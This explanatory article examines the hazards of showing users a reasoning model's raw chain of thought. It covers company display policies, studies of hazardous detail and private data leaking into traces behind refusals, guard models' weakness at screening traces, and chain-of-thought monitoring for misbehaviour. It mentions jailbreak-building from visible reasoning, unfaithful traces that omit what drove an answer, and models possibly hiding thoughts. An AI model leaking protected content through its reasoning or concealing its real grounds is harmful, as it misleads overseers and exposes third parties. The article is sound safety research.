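# Safety hazards of showing users a model's raw reasoning

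## What raw reasoning is and who shows it

A reasoning model is a large language model (a program that generates text one small piece, or token, at a time) that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train models to do this because it improves the answers, especially in mathematics, programming and other tasks with many steps. The output begins with the *reasoning trace*, also called "raw reasoning" or "chain of thought", which is the unedited text in which the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks them and drops some. The *final answer*, the part addressed to the user, comes after it.

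A company that sells access to such a model has to choose whether to show users the whole trace, a filtered version, or nothing. The trace often contains things that the final answer leaves out, which is the reason both for wanting to read it and for wanting to hide it. OpenAI hid the trace when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Several competitors showed theirs over the following months. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were all hiding the raw traces of their main commercial models.

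### One question, two texts

A small arithmetic question in Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, serves to show the two parts: what is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, that is, the largest whole number that divides both? The guide no longer prints raw traces, so the working it gives for this question is a tidied summary of five short lines. A raw trace would probably ramble more. Here is an invented one, on the pattern of restating, trying and checking that Anthropic describes:

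> The user wants the GCD of 1071 and 462. Could factor both. 462 = 2 × 231 = 2 × 3 × 77, so 2, 3, 7, 11. 1071 is odd, digits add to 9, so 9 × 119. 119 is prime? No, 7 × 17. Shared: 3 and 7, so 21. Check with Euclid. 1071 − 924 = 147. 462 − 441 = 21. 147 is 7 × 21, nothing left over. Good, 21. Show the factoring too? Euclid is cleaner, use that.

The final answer in Anthropic's example opens with a heading, names Euclid's algorithm and explains that the method is to divide repeatedly and take remainders. It shows that 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21 and 147 = 7 × 21, so the result is 21, the last remainder before zero. It leaves out that the model first factored both numbers, briefly mistook 119 for a prime and then chose which method to present.

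This example is harmless, but if the question were about a poison, the reasoning left out of the answer might contain the information the answer was supposed to withhold. A *trace-only leak* is harmful or protected information that appears in the trace but not in the final answer. Much of the safety case against showing raw reasoning depends on how often such leaks happen and how bad they are.

The trace is rougher than the answer partly because developers often want it that way. They put a good deal of training into a model's tone, manners and compliance with content policies when it addresses people, but many don't apply this training to the trace. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), published when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explains that Anthropic did not apply its usual character training to the model's thought process because it wanted to give the model "maximum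 leeway" in reaching an answer. It warns readers to expect some incorrect, misleading or half-baked thoughts, in a colder voice than Claude's normal one.

OpenAI had another reason not to train o1's traces to comply with policies or please readers. It wanted the option of reading them for signs of misbehaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the user, and it argued in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that this works only if the traces have had no such training. In the same post, OpenAI reported that it did teach o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. On a set of difficult prompts, including jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safety training), o1-preview gave safe responses 93.4% of the time, against 71.4% for the older GPT-4o. That looks like a real gain. Because o1 was taught to work through its rules before answering, its traces probably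 also discuss those rules and the requests they forbid.

Companies that intend to leave reasoning traces out of training have not always managed to do so. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research discusses OpenAI's admission that this happened in some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs according to a score) for its recent models, where the language models that assigned the scores could read the traces. Redwood adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Traces from these models may therefore be somewhat less raw than the companies intended.

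### Four forms of display

A provider that shows the trace *raw* gives the user every word of it, including false starts. *Redaction* hides only the parts that the provider judges harmful. Anthropic used redaction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a thought process turned to dangerous material, the user saw a notice that the rest of it was not available for that response.

A *reasoning summary* replaces the trace with a shorter account written by a second model. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, someone asks for the capital of France. According to the summary, the model had the answer at once and then considered adding a hint of the city's history, art and culture. The final answer is six words long and includes none of that. Like a raw trace, a summary can contain material that the answer omits, although the second model can leave out the worst of it.

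Finally, the provider can *withhold* the trace and show the user only the final answer. Developers who build on the model may still receive the full trace in encrypted form, which they cannot read but send back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Companies can combine these forms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined raw display with redaction, and a company may show summaries in its chat application while sending outside developers nothing unless they ask. So the claim that a company "shows its reasoning" is unclear unless it specifies the product, the default setting and the year.

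### From o1 to summaries

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in a post with a short passage near the end headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought". In it, OpenAI said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It also said it did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". "Unaligned" here seems to mean not trained to follow the company's policies.

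Two of these reasons depend on each other. If monitoring requires an untrained trace, and such a trace may contain things OpenAI would never publish, then OpenAI can monitor the model only by keeping the trace private. On this view the hidden trace still serves safety, because OpenAI's staff and systems can read it. Users cannot, and OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. It tried to make up for them by teaching the model to include useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and by showing a summary.

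The post also gives a commercial reason, competitive advantage. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the release that day, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on its model's reasoning. Training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities is usually called *distillation*. The post does not rank its reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about safety. OpenAI's later statements show both motives but not their relative weight. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for developers, gives safety as the only reason users see just summaries. The company's November 2026 documentation, however, describes how OpenAI discards stored reasoning when a customer switches to another family of models, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation".

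Willison (2024) reported in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers who used o1 through the API paid for every token of a trace they could not see, while users of the ChatGPT application at least got a summary. He wrote that, for someone who builds products on these models, hiding how the model had handled a complex prompt "feels like a big step backwards".

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead showed the whole trace to all users when it released R1 in January 2025. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, the feature became hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to be more open. The post gives no figures for the popularity, so the claim is best read as an observer's impression. DeepSeek also had less to protect by hiding the text, because R1 is an open-weight model, which means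 DeepSeek published its parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run it and read every trace it generates.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 with its thought process visible to users. It explained the reasons for and against showing the reasoning at more length than OpenAI had. The first reason in favor was trust, since users who can follow the reasoning can check answers more easily and perhaps get better ones. Anthropic also cited its own alignment research (research on making models act as their developers intend), which had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to spot possible deception. Its last reason was that the traces are interesting, as some of its researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and physics had found Claude's way of working through a hard problem eerily like their own.

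The first downside was the traces' cold, uneven prose. A more serious one was doubt about their *faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the model's answer. Anthropic's results up to then suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they never mention in the trace, and the company concluded that it could not rest strong safety arguments on reading the thoughts of current models. This also weakens the first benefit, because a user who checks an answer against its trace may be relying on an incomplete account.

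Anthropic also had a security concern, that malicious users might study the visible reasoning to build better jailbreaks. A much more speculative concern was that models which learn in training that their thoughts will be displayed might reason less predictably or hide certain thoughts. Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider it for each future release, since the security concerns would grow as models became more capable.

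OpenAI and Anthropic therefore reached opposite decisions about much the same thing, a trace that nobody had trained to be presentable. Anthropic had judged this model safe to release under the same level of precautions as its predecessors, and it thought the risk of showing the trace tolerable if a filter caught the worst passages. It expected to hide such passages only rarely, when the potential for harm was high, and named child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons as topics. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also made raw reasoning accessible in the same period. The *xAI Grok 3 Mini Beta model card* from Box, a firm that offers outside models to its customers, gives a release date of 9 April 2025 and notes that the model's raw thinking traces are accessible.

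In May 2025, at its annual developer conference, Google replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio, its web tool for trying out the Gemini models, with summaries. Google's *Gemini API I/O updates* presents the change as a help to developers, who would get a digest of the raw thoughts "with headers, relevant details and tool calls" (tool calls are the model's requests to outside programs such as a search engine). *Gemini 2.5*, Google's announcement for a wider public, also describes the new format as clearer.

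Many developers did not find it helpful when Google replaced raw thoughts with summaries. In a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Massive Regression*, one wrote that the raw thoughts had been "incredibly helpful for debugging" because they showed where the model was going wrong. A Google representative confirmed the change and asked people to describe what they used raw thoughts for. A longer reply from the company in the same thread pointed out that the API had already been without raw thoughts for some months, and that summaries could not make the model worse because it still reasoned in full before the summary was written. The reply also argued that summaries made the Gemini app a better product because very few of its users ever read the thoughts. This product design argument may well be right about ordinary users of a chat app, but it does not address the complaint of a developer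 looking for an error.

Anthropic also restricted access to raw reasoning that month, but less severely. With the Claude 4 models, it began using a smaller model to condense long thought processes, and said this was necessary only about 5% of the time because most traces were short enough to display in full. That explains why the Social Science Research Council's post could still describe Anthropic's policy as the most transparent of any company's in June 2025. Anthropic said much the same about summarization in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. By late 2026, the full text was no longer available through the API. Anthropic stated then that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that the purpose of summaries is to prevent misuse.

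### Practice in late 2026

xAI had moved as well. Documentation from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building software on top of language models, states for Grok 4.3 that xAI's current models return only a summary, and xAI's *Reasoning*, which the company last updated on 23 November 2026, describes summaries for Grok 4.7. The Gemini guide from Google is equally plain that only the summary leaves the programming interface.

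Developers of open-weight models cannot hide the raw reasoning from the people who run them, so the *deployer*, the company or person who builds a product on the model, decides whether users see it. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells deployers of its open-weight gpt-oss models that they can use the raw trace for analysis and safety research but should not show it to their users. It recommends showing a summary instead, written by a second model that also blocks harmful content, but it cannot enforce this advice through the published weights.

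The table gives what each company's documentation for developers promises. Chat applications may differ.

| Company and models | As of | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude | November 2026 | Never the raw trace. A summary by default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models; on later ones nothing, unless the developer asks for a summary |
| OpenAI: GPT | November 2026 | Nothing by default; a summary on request |
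| Google: Gemini 3 and 2.5 | September 2026 | Nothing by default; a summary on request |
| xAI: Grok 4.7 | November 2026 | A summary |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss (open weights) | Undated | The raw trace, with advice to show users only a summary |

The four companies also return the trace in encrypted form for at least some requests, and they all charge for the full trace regardless of how much of it the customer can read. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can get summaries from the latest models. Several recent Claude models may refuse requests to write their internal reasoning into the final answer, which would otherwise be an obvious way around the restriction. For long tasks, Anthropic now offers short progress updates in which the model tells the user what it has just found and what it will do next. Developers can display these updates while the reasoning stays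 hidden. The updates are messages to the user, so they are more like a final answer than a trace.

The case against showing users raw reasoning rests on three hazards. A trace can include dangerous technical detail even when the final answer refuses to give it. It can repeat information meant to stay private, such as personal data or the *system prompt*, the instructions that a deployer gives the model before the user's first message. It can also show people who attack a model's safeguards what the model weighed before it refused, which helps them write a better jailbreak. The argument on the other side is that traces help with oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring the trace for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

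## Hazardous technical content in the reasoning behind a refusal

A model has to recognise that a request is dangerous before it can refuse it, and it may do so by recalling information about the subject. A reasoning model writes this information in its trace. If someone asks how to make a certain poison, for example, the trace might restate the question and then describe what the poison consists of and how people have made it. The reasons for refusing, that this is illegal and could kill someone, might appear only several lines later. The final answer is a one-sentence apology, but a user who can see the trace can still read how the poison is made.

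Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that DeepSeek-R1, soon after its release, sometimes produced hazardous content in its reasoning before refusing. Whether R1 refused usually depended on whether its trace raised the question of safety, which sometimes happened late. When asked for help breaking into the United Nations' computer networks, R1 went through several possible methods before noting that this was illegal, then refused in a single sentence. Models that don't reason in writing tend to refuse immediately, without first producing text that could reveal hazardous details.

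Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, describe in more detail what goes wrong in such traces. To make smaller models safer, they trained them on R1's safe responses. This helped less than they expected, so they examined the traces to find out why. In some, R1 never recognised that the request was harmful, which they call a lack of safety awareness. In others, it recognised the harm and carried on anyway, which they call overthinking. Overthinking includes wavering over whether to help, or over harmless details of the request, such as a persona the user wants the model to adopt. It also includes "harmful additions", details in the trace that would help someone carry out the harmful plan, and these come closest to the hazardous content that can sit behind a refusal. The remaining fault is a mismatch between reasoning and answer,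 but they describe the opposite case, in which the trace concludes that the model should refuse and the answer helps anyway.

Zhang and colleagues found at least one of these faults in 93.4% of R1's responses to harmful questions wrapped in known jailbreaks, as judged by OpenAI's o3 model. This figure is not a leak rate, because it includes traces that only wavered over a persona.

A model does not seem to need all this text to reach the right decision. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on much shorter traces, and on traces that checked the request against a fixed list of eight kinds of harm. For a small model derived from R1, the share of harmful questions that drew an unsafe response fell from 63.3% to 7.3% with short traces and to 4.0% with the checklist, averaged over plain questions and two kinds of attack. The share of innocent questions the model refused rose from 0.8% to between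 10% and 12%. The harmful questions in the test were blatant, however, and a borderline question from someone who might be a chemistry student could well require the model to think about the chemistry before it can tell whether answering is safe.

Providers commonly check outputs with a *guard model*, a separate classifier that judges whether a text is unsafe. If the guard model receives only the final answer, it correctly labels the refusal safe and lets the whole output through, including the hazardous reasoning trace. A benchmark that scores only final answers also counts the refusal as a success. If the interface displays text as the model writes it, the user sees the hazardous detail before there is a refusal to check.

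### A thousand invented requests

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 950 of 1,000 requests for hazardous technical help, but the traces for 95 of those refusals contain hazardous detail. A score based only on the model's answers would miss those 95 traces.

- Requests the model answers: 1,000 − 950 = 50
- Refusals with hazardous detail in the trace: 950 × 0.10 = 95
- Outputs that give hazardous detail to a reader of raw traces: 50 + 95 = 145

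Answer-only scoring reports 50 failures, or 5%. The reader of raw traces receives hazardous detail in 14.5% of cases, almost three times as many.

If *r* is the share of requests that the model refuses and *l* is the share of refusals that leak hazardous content in the reasoning, the share of outputs that expose such content is (1 − *r*) + *rl*. Raising the refusal rate shrinks only the first term. For 1,000 requests with *l* fixed at 10%, raising the refusal rate from 95% to 99% cuts the failures in answers from 50 to 10, a fivefold improvement on the usual score. The leaks rise from 95 to 99 because there are more refusals that can contain them. A reader of the raw traces therefore gets 109 hazardous outputs instead of 145, only a quarter fewer. Better safety training might lower *l* too, which would reduce the total further.

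### Measured rates

The early evidence on *l* comes mostly from R1 and the smaller models that DeepSeek derived from it. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of these models on harmful questions from StrongReject, a set of 310 requests that break usage policies, and on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, judged the trace and the answer in each response separately.

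| Verdict | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Trace and answer both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongReject, 35% of the safe answers came with an unsafe trace (22.4 out of 63.5), and on WildJailbreak 14% did. Both rates are higher than the 10% in the invented example, but they cover all safe answers, some of which may not be refusals.

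These figures pool models of very different quality, so the leak rate probably overstates the problem for the full R1. Llama Guard judged 84.7% of the full R1's complete responses to StrongReject safe, but only 19.2% of those from the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. Llama Guard may also have misjudged some traces. It agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 complete responses, but that check did not cover traces on their own, and later studies found that guard models of this family judge traces poorly.

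Zhou and colleagues used a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and applied the same instructions to traces and answers. The table has their results for the full R1.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Safe answers | Safe traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (laws and company policies) | 5,694 | 51.6% | 48.5% | 3.1 points |
| MITRE (cyber attacks) | 377 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.6 points |
| Code interpreter (misuse of code execution) | 500 | 49.6% | 38.9% | 10.7 points |
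| WildGuard (jailbreaks) | 810 | 33.2% | 18.9% | 14.3 points |

The last column is a lower limit on trace-only leaks, because it equals the share of outputs with an unsafe trace and a safe answer minus the share with a safe trace and an unsafe answer. At least 6% of R1's safe answers on AIR-Bench had an unsafe trace (3.1 of 51.6 percentage points), as did at least 43% on WildGuard. On the cyber attack test, R1 gave a safe answer to only 7.4% of prompts, so leaks behind refusals were a small part of its unsafe output there.

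*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that traces were more harmful on average than answers for every model tested, whether open-weight or accessed through a company's API. The unsafe outputs came largely from a few small models, including two R1 derivatives also tested in SafeChain. Average severity doesn't measure how many refusals leak harmful content in their traces, but the difference is in the same direction as in the earlier results.

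Training on safer traces has not fully removed the problem either. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) prints a trace from a model trained on a set of safe traces that Jiang and colleagues had published. Given a request about hunting a protected animal, the model notes that this is illegal without authorisation, then discusses how one might track the animal. Reasoning can also expose private records. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found that 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, contained private records in the reasoning but not in the answer.

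None of this gives a rate for the main commercial models of late 2026. Their providers return at most a summary of the reasoning, so only they can directly measure what the raw traces contain. The rate may be lower than in open-weight models. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, needed many unsafe traces to train a detector for questions with images, and took them only from open-weight models because the commercial models' safety training and filtering got in the way. This is weak evidence, though, because a filter can remove hazardous content that the model has already written in its raw trace.

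### Why guard models struggle with traces

A provider could run the guard model on the trace as well as the answer, but guard models are noticeably worse at judging traces than answers. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by testing six moderation tools on 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6). Three AI safety researchers had judged about half of these texts unsafe by majority vote.

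The usual score for such tools is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the flagged texts are unsafe) and recall (how many of the unsafe texts the tool flags). A perfect tool scores 100%. Every tool scored lower on traces than on answers for each of the three models with published results. The first version of Llama Guard dropped the most, from 42.1% on Grok's answers to 6.9% on Grok's traces. Llama Guard 4, the newest version in the test, fell from 45.3% on Claude's answers to 23.0% on Claude's traces.

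The tools were also poor at judging answers. When half the texts are unsafe, a tool that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67%. Such a tool would be useless in practice, but the tools in the pilot, which are products that companies use as filters, all scored below 54% on traces.

Some of the drops were tiny, especially on Gemini, where Llama Guard 3 lost 0.2 points. The Gemini drops may have been so small because Google had already stopped returning raw thoughts through its API. Li and colleagues may instead have had summaries, which read more like answers.

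Guard models had improved by August 2026, though traces remained the harder task. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe, and gave each to two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. They also gave each prompt to copies of both models that had been altered to remove the tendency to refuse. Three larger language models labelled every prompt, trace and answer by majority vote and had to quote the passage that justified the label. Human annotators took over when no usable quotation supported the label.

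The resulting benchmark has 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer. Unsafe content appears in 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers. These figures don't measure how often an ordinary model leaks such content, because half of the models had their refusals deliberately removed. Wu and colleagues also dropped outputs with a missing trace or answer, which removed more than a third of the 7,972 possible combinations. The benchmark is better suited to testing guard models, because it contains plenty of both safe and unsafe text.

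| 18 guard models | Prompts | Answers | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 75.75% | 70.53% | 66.31% |
| Best model on traces (YuFeng-XGuard-8B) | 88.27% | 86.11% | 84.26% |
| Worst model on traces (the first Llama Guard) | 39.91% | 34.69% | 24.34% |

Fourteen of the 18 guard models scored highest on prompts, next highest on answers and lowest on traces. Flagging every trace in this benchmark would score about 63%. The average guard model scored only slightly higher, and at least six scored lower. The gap between traces and answers averaged only about four points, far less than the worst drops in the 2025 pilot, and was under two points for the best model. Most of the 18 did much worse on traces when the prompt disguised its harmful content, and the best model's score fell to 38.85%.

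Reasoning traces are hard for guard models to screen partly because they are long. Li and colleagues found traces of more than 3,000 tokens, while answers in two standard moderation benchmarks were mostly under 500. *HarmThoughts* (2026) contains 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces, labelled sentence by sentence. These traces average about 56 sentences, and a guard model may have to find a few harmful ones among them.

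Developers trained most guard models on questions and finished answers, where a safe ending is good evidence that the whole text is safe. It is weak evidence in a trace, which contains many turns such as "wait" and "however" and may still end in a proper refusal. Xiang and colleagues show the same problem in an example with images, where a trace gives instructions for getting past the lock on an electrical distribution box and then advises calling a professional. Guard models that focus on the question and the answer tend to accept the trace because of that advice.

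Training on traces helps a good deal. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter guard model this way, and it scored 91.8% on traces from open-weight models and 81.4% on traces from commercial ones. Llama Guard 4 scored 33.7% on the commercial traces. Much of the improvement seems to come from instructions that specify what to look for. On the commercial traces, GPT-4o scored 65.6% with Llama Guard's instructions and 80.2% with instructions written for traces. Wu and colleagues did not include Li's guard model among the 18 they tested, so there is no independent result for it on their benchmark. It also takes nearly six seconds per text, compared with a fifth of a second for Llama Guard 3, because it writes an analysis before each verdict.

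Even the best guard model in Wu and colleagues' test missed 13.65% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77% of safe ones. If those rates held for the 950 refusals in the invented example, the model would catch 82 of the 95 leaks and miss 13. It would also flag about 135 of the 855 harmless traces, so a provider that hid every flagged trace would hide more harmless traces than hazardous ones. The real error rates could well be worse, because all of these traces end in a refusal, and such traces mislead guard models most easily.

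Hiding only the dangerous passage requires the guard model to find it. Wu and colleagues compared the passages that guard models gave as reasons with those that annotators had picked. The word overlap scored below 15% for every model that gave reasons. That measure is strict, because two people can quote different sentences to make the same point. In a study by Li and colleagues, human reviewers judged that the team's own model pointed to relevant evidence for 89.2% of 120 risky traces. The two results are hard to compare, but a filter that recognises a bad trace may not be able to identify which lines to cut.

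### How much of the flagged text is usable

All these rates count text that a judge considered unsafe, which is a lower bar than being useful for doing harm. The safety case against showing raw traces depends on how much of the text judged unsafe would actually help someone do harm.

Some of the flagged material contains no usable instructions. Li and colleagues label a trace harmful if it contains instructions someone could act on, and "potentially harmful" if it hints at a method without the details needed to carry it out. They count both as unsafe when they calculate F1. In the part of their training set drawn from two safety benchmarks, 1,385 of the 3,848 unsafe traces (36%) were only potentially harmful. They chose that mix, so it doesn't show how often such traces occur naturally. If the same share applied to the 95 leaks in the invented example, 61 would contain usable instructions.

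In the R1 tests on AIR-Bench and cyber attacks, GPT-4o applied an even stricter rule, under which a text was safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the harmful request. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples of a trace less safe than its answer, the request was to reword articles so that plagiarism checkers would miss them. R1's reasoning identified the problem and considered legitimate ways to paraphrase instead. Zhou and colleagues call such cases less severe, and this one seems to do little harm.

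To be hazardous, the detail must also be correct and complete. A trace often lacks a finished procedure because it contains guesses and dead ends, and a model that is about to refuse is unlikely to work out the remaining steps. But a trace may include the model's corrections of its own mistakes, which a polished answer would omit, and stronger models should make fewer mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared R1 and one of its derivatives with similar models that do not reason in writing, using questions where both models in a pair gave unsafe responses. Two automatic scoring models rated the reasoning models' responses as more helpful. However, these scores reflect how useful a response looks, and nobody tested whether the advice worked.

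Harm is also lower when the information is already public. In the United Nations example, the trace mentions broad kinds of attack and one famous breach that newspapers covered at length, which would teach a would-be intruder almost nothing. A trace that brought together scattered facts about a pathogen, or filled a gap in the published literature, could do more harm. The grading rules in these studies are based on whether a text helps with the request and don't account for what the same person could find with a search engine. A general remark about phishing and a rare laboratory detail can therefore both count as one unsafe trace.

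The human and model graders were also better able to recognise dangerous-looking text than to test it. Li and colleagues' three annotators were AI safety researchers, one with more than ten years in the field. Jiang and colleagues used a guard model to measure leak rates, and the other main studies mostly used general language models. Specialists should judge leaks about biological and chemical weapons, because a single usable leak could matter more than thousands of vague ones. They would have to read the traces behind refusals, mark the errors and missing steps, and identify what a determined person could not already have found elsewhere.

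## System prompts, policies and private data repeated in the reasoning

A trace can also expose text that is confidential in one setting but would be harmless elsewhere. Most of this text comes from the model's input. A deployer gives the model instructions and often records, and the model copies parts of both into its reasoning, sometimes including the rule against revealing them.

Models copy this material into their reasoning because of how they generate text. Each token depends on the text before it, including what the model has just written, so repeating a rule next to the user's question probably makes the rule easier to apply. Training can strengthen this tendency, as it probably did when OpenAI taught o1 to reason about its safety rules. Rules against revealing information are especially awkward, because the obvious way to check whether a reply would reveal the information is to write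 it down in the reasoning.

### A shop's discount limit

Suppose a bicycle shop puts an assistant on its website. The system prompt tells the model to offer 5% to customers who ask for a discount, to go as high as 12% if a customer is about to leave, and never to disclose the 12% limit. A customer who has already had the 5% offer on a €1,200 bicycle asks whether the shop can do any better. The trace might run like this:

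> They have the 5% offer and want more. Instructions: up to 12% if they're about to leave, never disclose the limit. Are they leaving? Doesn't sound like it, just asking. 12% would be 1,056. Too early for that. Try 7%, so 1,116. Don't mention 12.

The final answer offers the bicycle for €1,116 without revealing the lower price. A customer who can read the trace knows that the shop would accept €1,056 if they threatened to leave.

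A guard model would not catch this leak, because nothing in the trace is unsafe in the usual sense. The figure is secret only because this shop wants it to be. The shop could search each trace for "12%" before displaying it, but the search would miss "twelve per cent" and "1,056".

### Who is harmed

Exposing a deployer's instructions mainly harms the deployer. The shop loses €60 on this sale, and a competitor could copy its sales instructions. But the customer gains the same €60, so there may be no net harm, and the public may benefit from the exposure of hidden instructions that work against users.

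The model learns much of the developer's safety policy from training, not from the system prompt. A trace might restate where the model draws the line between a permitted chemistry question and a forbidden one. This reveals little if the developer has already published the policy. Otherwise, an attacker who learns which details led to a refusal could get the model's help in harming other people.

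A reasoning trace that repeats personal data from the context can harm the person the data describes. Users aren't harmed by reading their own address in a trace, so the serious cases involve someone else, such as another patient in a hospital's records or a friend whose messages an email assistant has read. These people usually don't know that the model has their data, and they can't change the system prompt.

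OpenAI's guide advises deployers not to show users the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, because the trace may contain harmful content and may reveal things the deployer did not mean to share, "like rules specified in the instructions given to the model". The guide has no figures on how often this happens.

Deployers can't avoid the problem by discarding the trace immediately. The gpt-oss models can call outside tools in the middle of their reasoning, and OpenAI tells deployers to keep the trace and feed it back until the model has written its final answer. For one common type of interface, OpenAI also recommends that the software return the raw trace unless the request excludes it. A deployer who passes the whole response to a web page would therefore publish the reasoning by default.

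### Personal data in traces

There is more evidence about personal data than about instructions. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models profiles of 20 invented people, each with 26 pieces of information such as name, age and health conditions. They asked whether an assistant should share each piece in eight situations, including booking a restaurant table and making a medical appointment, for a total of 4,160 prompts. They told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values.

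The models almost entirely ignored the instruction to use placeholders in place of personal data. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in at most about 1% of their traces, and the full DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Real personal data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, and in 49% of R1's.

To find out why reasoning traces leak private data, Green and colleagues read 100 of the leaking traces. In about three quarters of the leaks, the model wrote out the one value the question concerned, as in "the user's age is 34". In another 16.5%, it wrote out several values. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

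When Green and colleagues made three of the models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of traces with private data rose by 12 percentage points on average, while the share of answers that disclosed nothing inappropriate rose by about 10 points. A developer who increases the reasoning budget could therefore truthfully report better privacy in the answers, even though anyone reading the traces would see more private data.

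Green and colleagues also tried replacing every private value in the finished trace with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. On average, the answers' privacy score rose by 3 points, but their score for including the information they should share fell by 8. The values in the trace seem to help some models answer, although the second score fell by only 2 points for QwQ-32B and rose by 5 for R1. A provider that hides the trace from users but leaves it intact for the model avoids this loss.

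The 19% to 78% range measures how often private data appears in the trace, not how often the wrong person reads it. In this test, the profile belongs to the assistant's user, so showing that user the trace would leak nothing, but sending it to the restaurant would expose private data. Hiding the trace does not fully protect the data, because the models sometimes began reasoning again inside the final answer. Green and colleagues found such text in 5.6% of outputs on average, and in 6.0% of R1's.

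*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* has a clearer case of private data reaching the wrong reader. Its invented deployers include a hospital, a tax office and a health insurer. Each system prompt contains the records of three fictitious people and a rule that the logged-in user may receive only their own data. The user then tries to get someone else's data in one or two ordinary sentences. The finding that 3% to 49% of replies leaked data only in the trace comes from this test of eight models with a reasoning mode. The table also gives the rate of leaks in answers, and the trace-only rate after the author added an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning.

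| Model | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace | Only in the trace, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 5% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 75% | 13% | 17% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0% | 49% | 50% |

A low trace-only rate does not always mean that a model protects private data. Gemma 4 31B seldom wrote out a protected record at all, but Apertus 8B, a Swiss open-weight model, had few trace-only leaks mainly because most of its replies revealed the data in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B is the most relevant case for deciding whether to show users the reasoning. A test of its answers alone would rate it as safe as Gemma, but half of its replies exposed a protected record in the reasoning.

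The added instruction did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks for any model, and it significantly increased them for one, Olmo 3 7B. The placeholder instruction in Green's experiments also failed. These results suggest that a deployer can't fix the problem by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

Some leaks happened when the user wasn't trying to get anyone's data. When asked about a deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B repeated other people's records in 32% of its replies, counting the reasoning and the answer together. The six other models in this test did so in 7% or fewer. Most of the requests in the study were attempts to obtain protected data, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to how often leaks occur in everyday use. The models are also all open-weight, as in Green's study.

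### Counting leaks and filtering them

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, use a broader definition of leakage. They mark the personal information in a prompt and count a leak whenever a marked item reappears in the model's output, ignoring differences in formatting. It makes no difference whether the item is in the reasoning or in the answer. They sort 11 types of information into three groups by risk:

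- mild: name, sex, job title and company
- medium: date of birth, phone number, personal email address, and the IP and MAC addresses that identify a device on a network
- high: credit card and social security numbers

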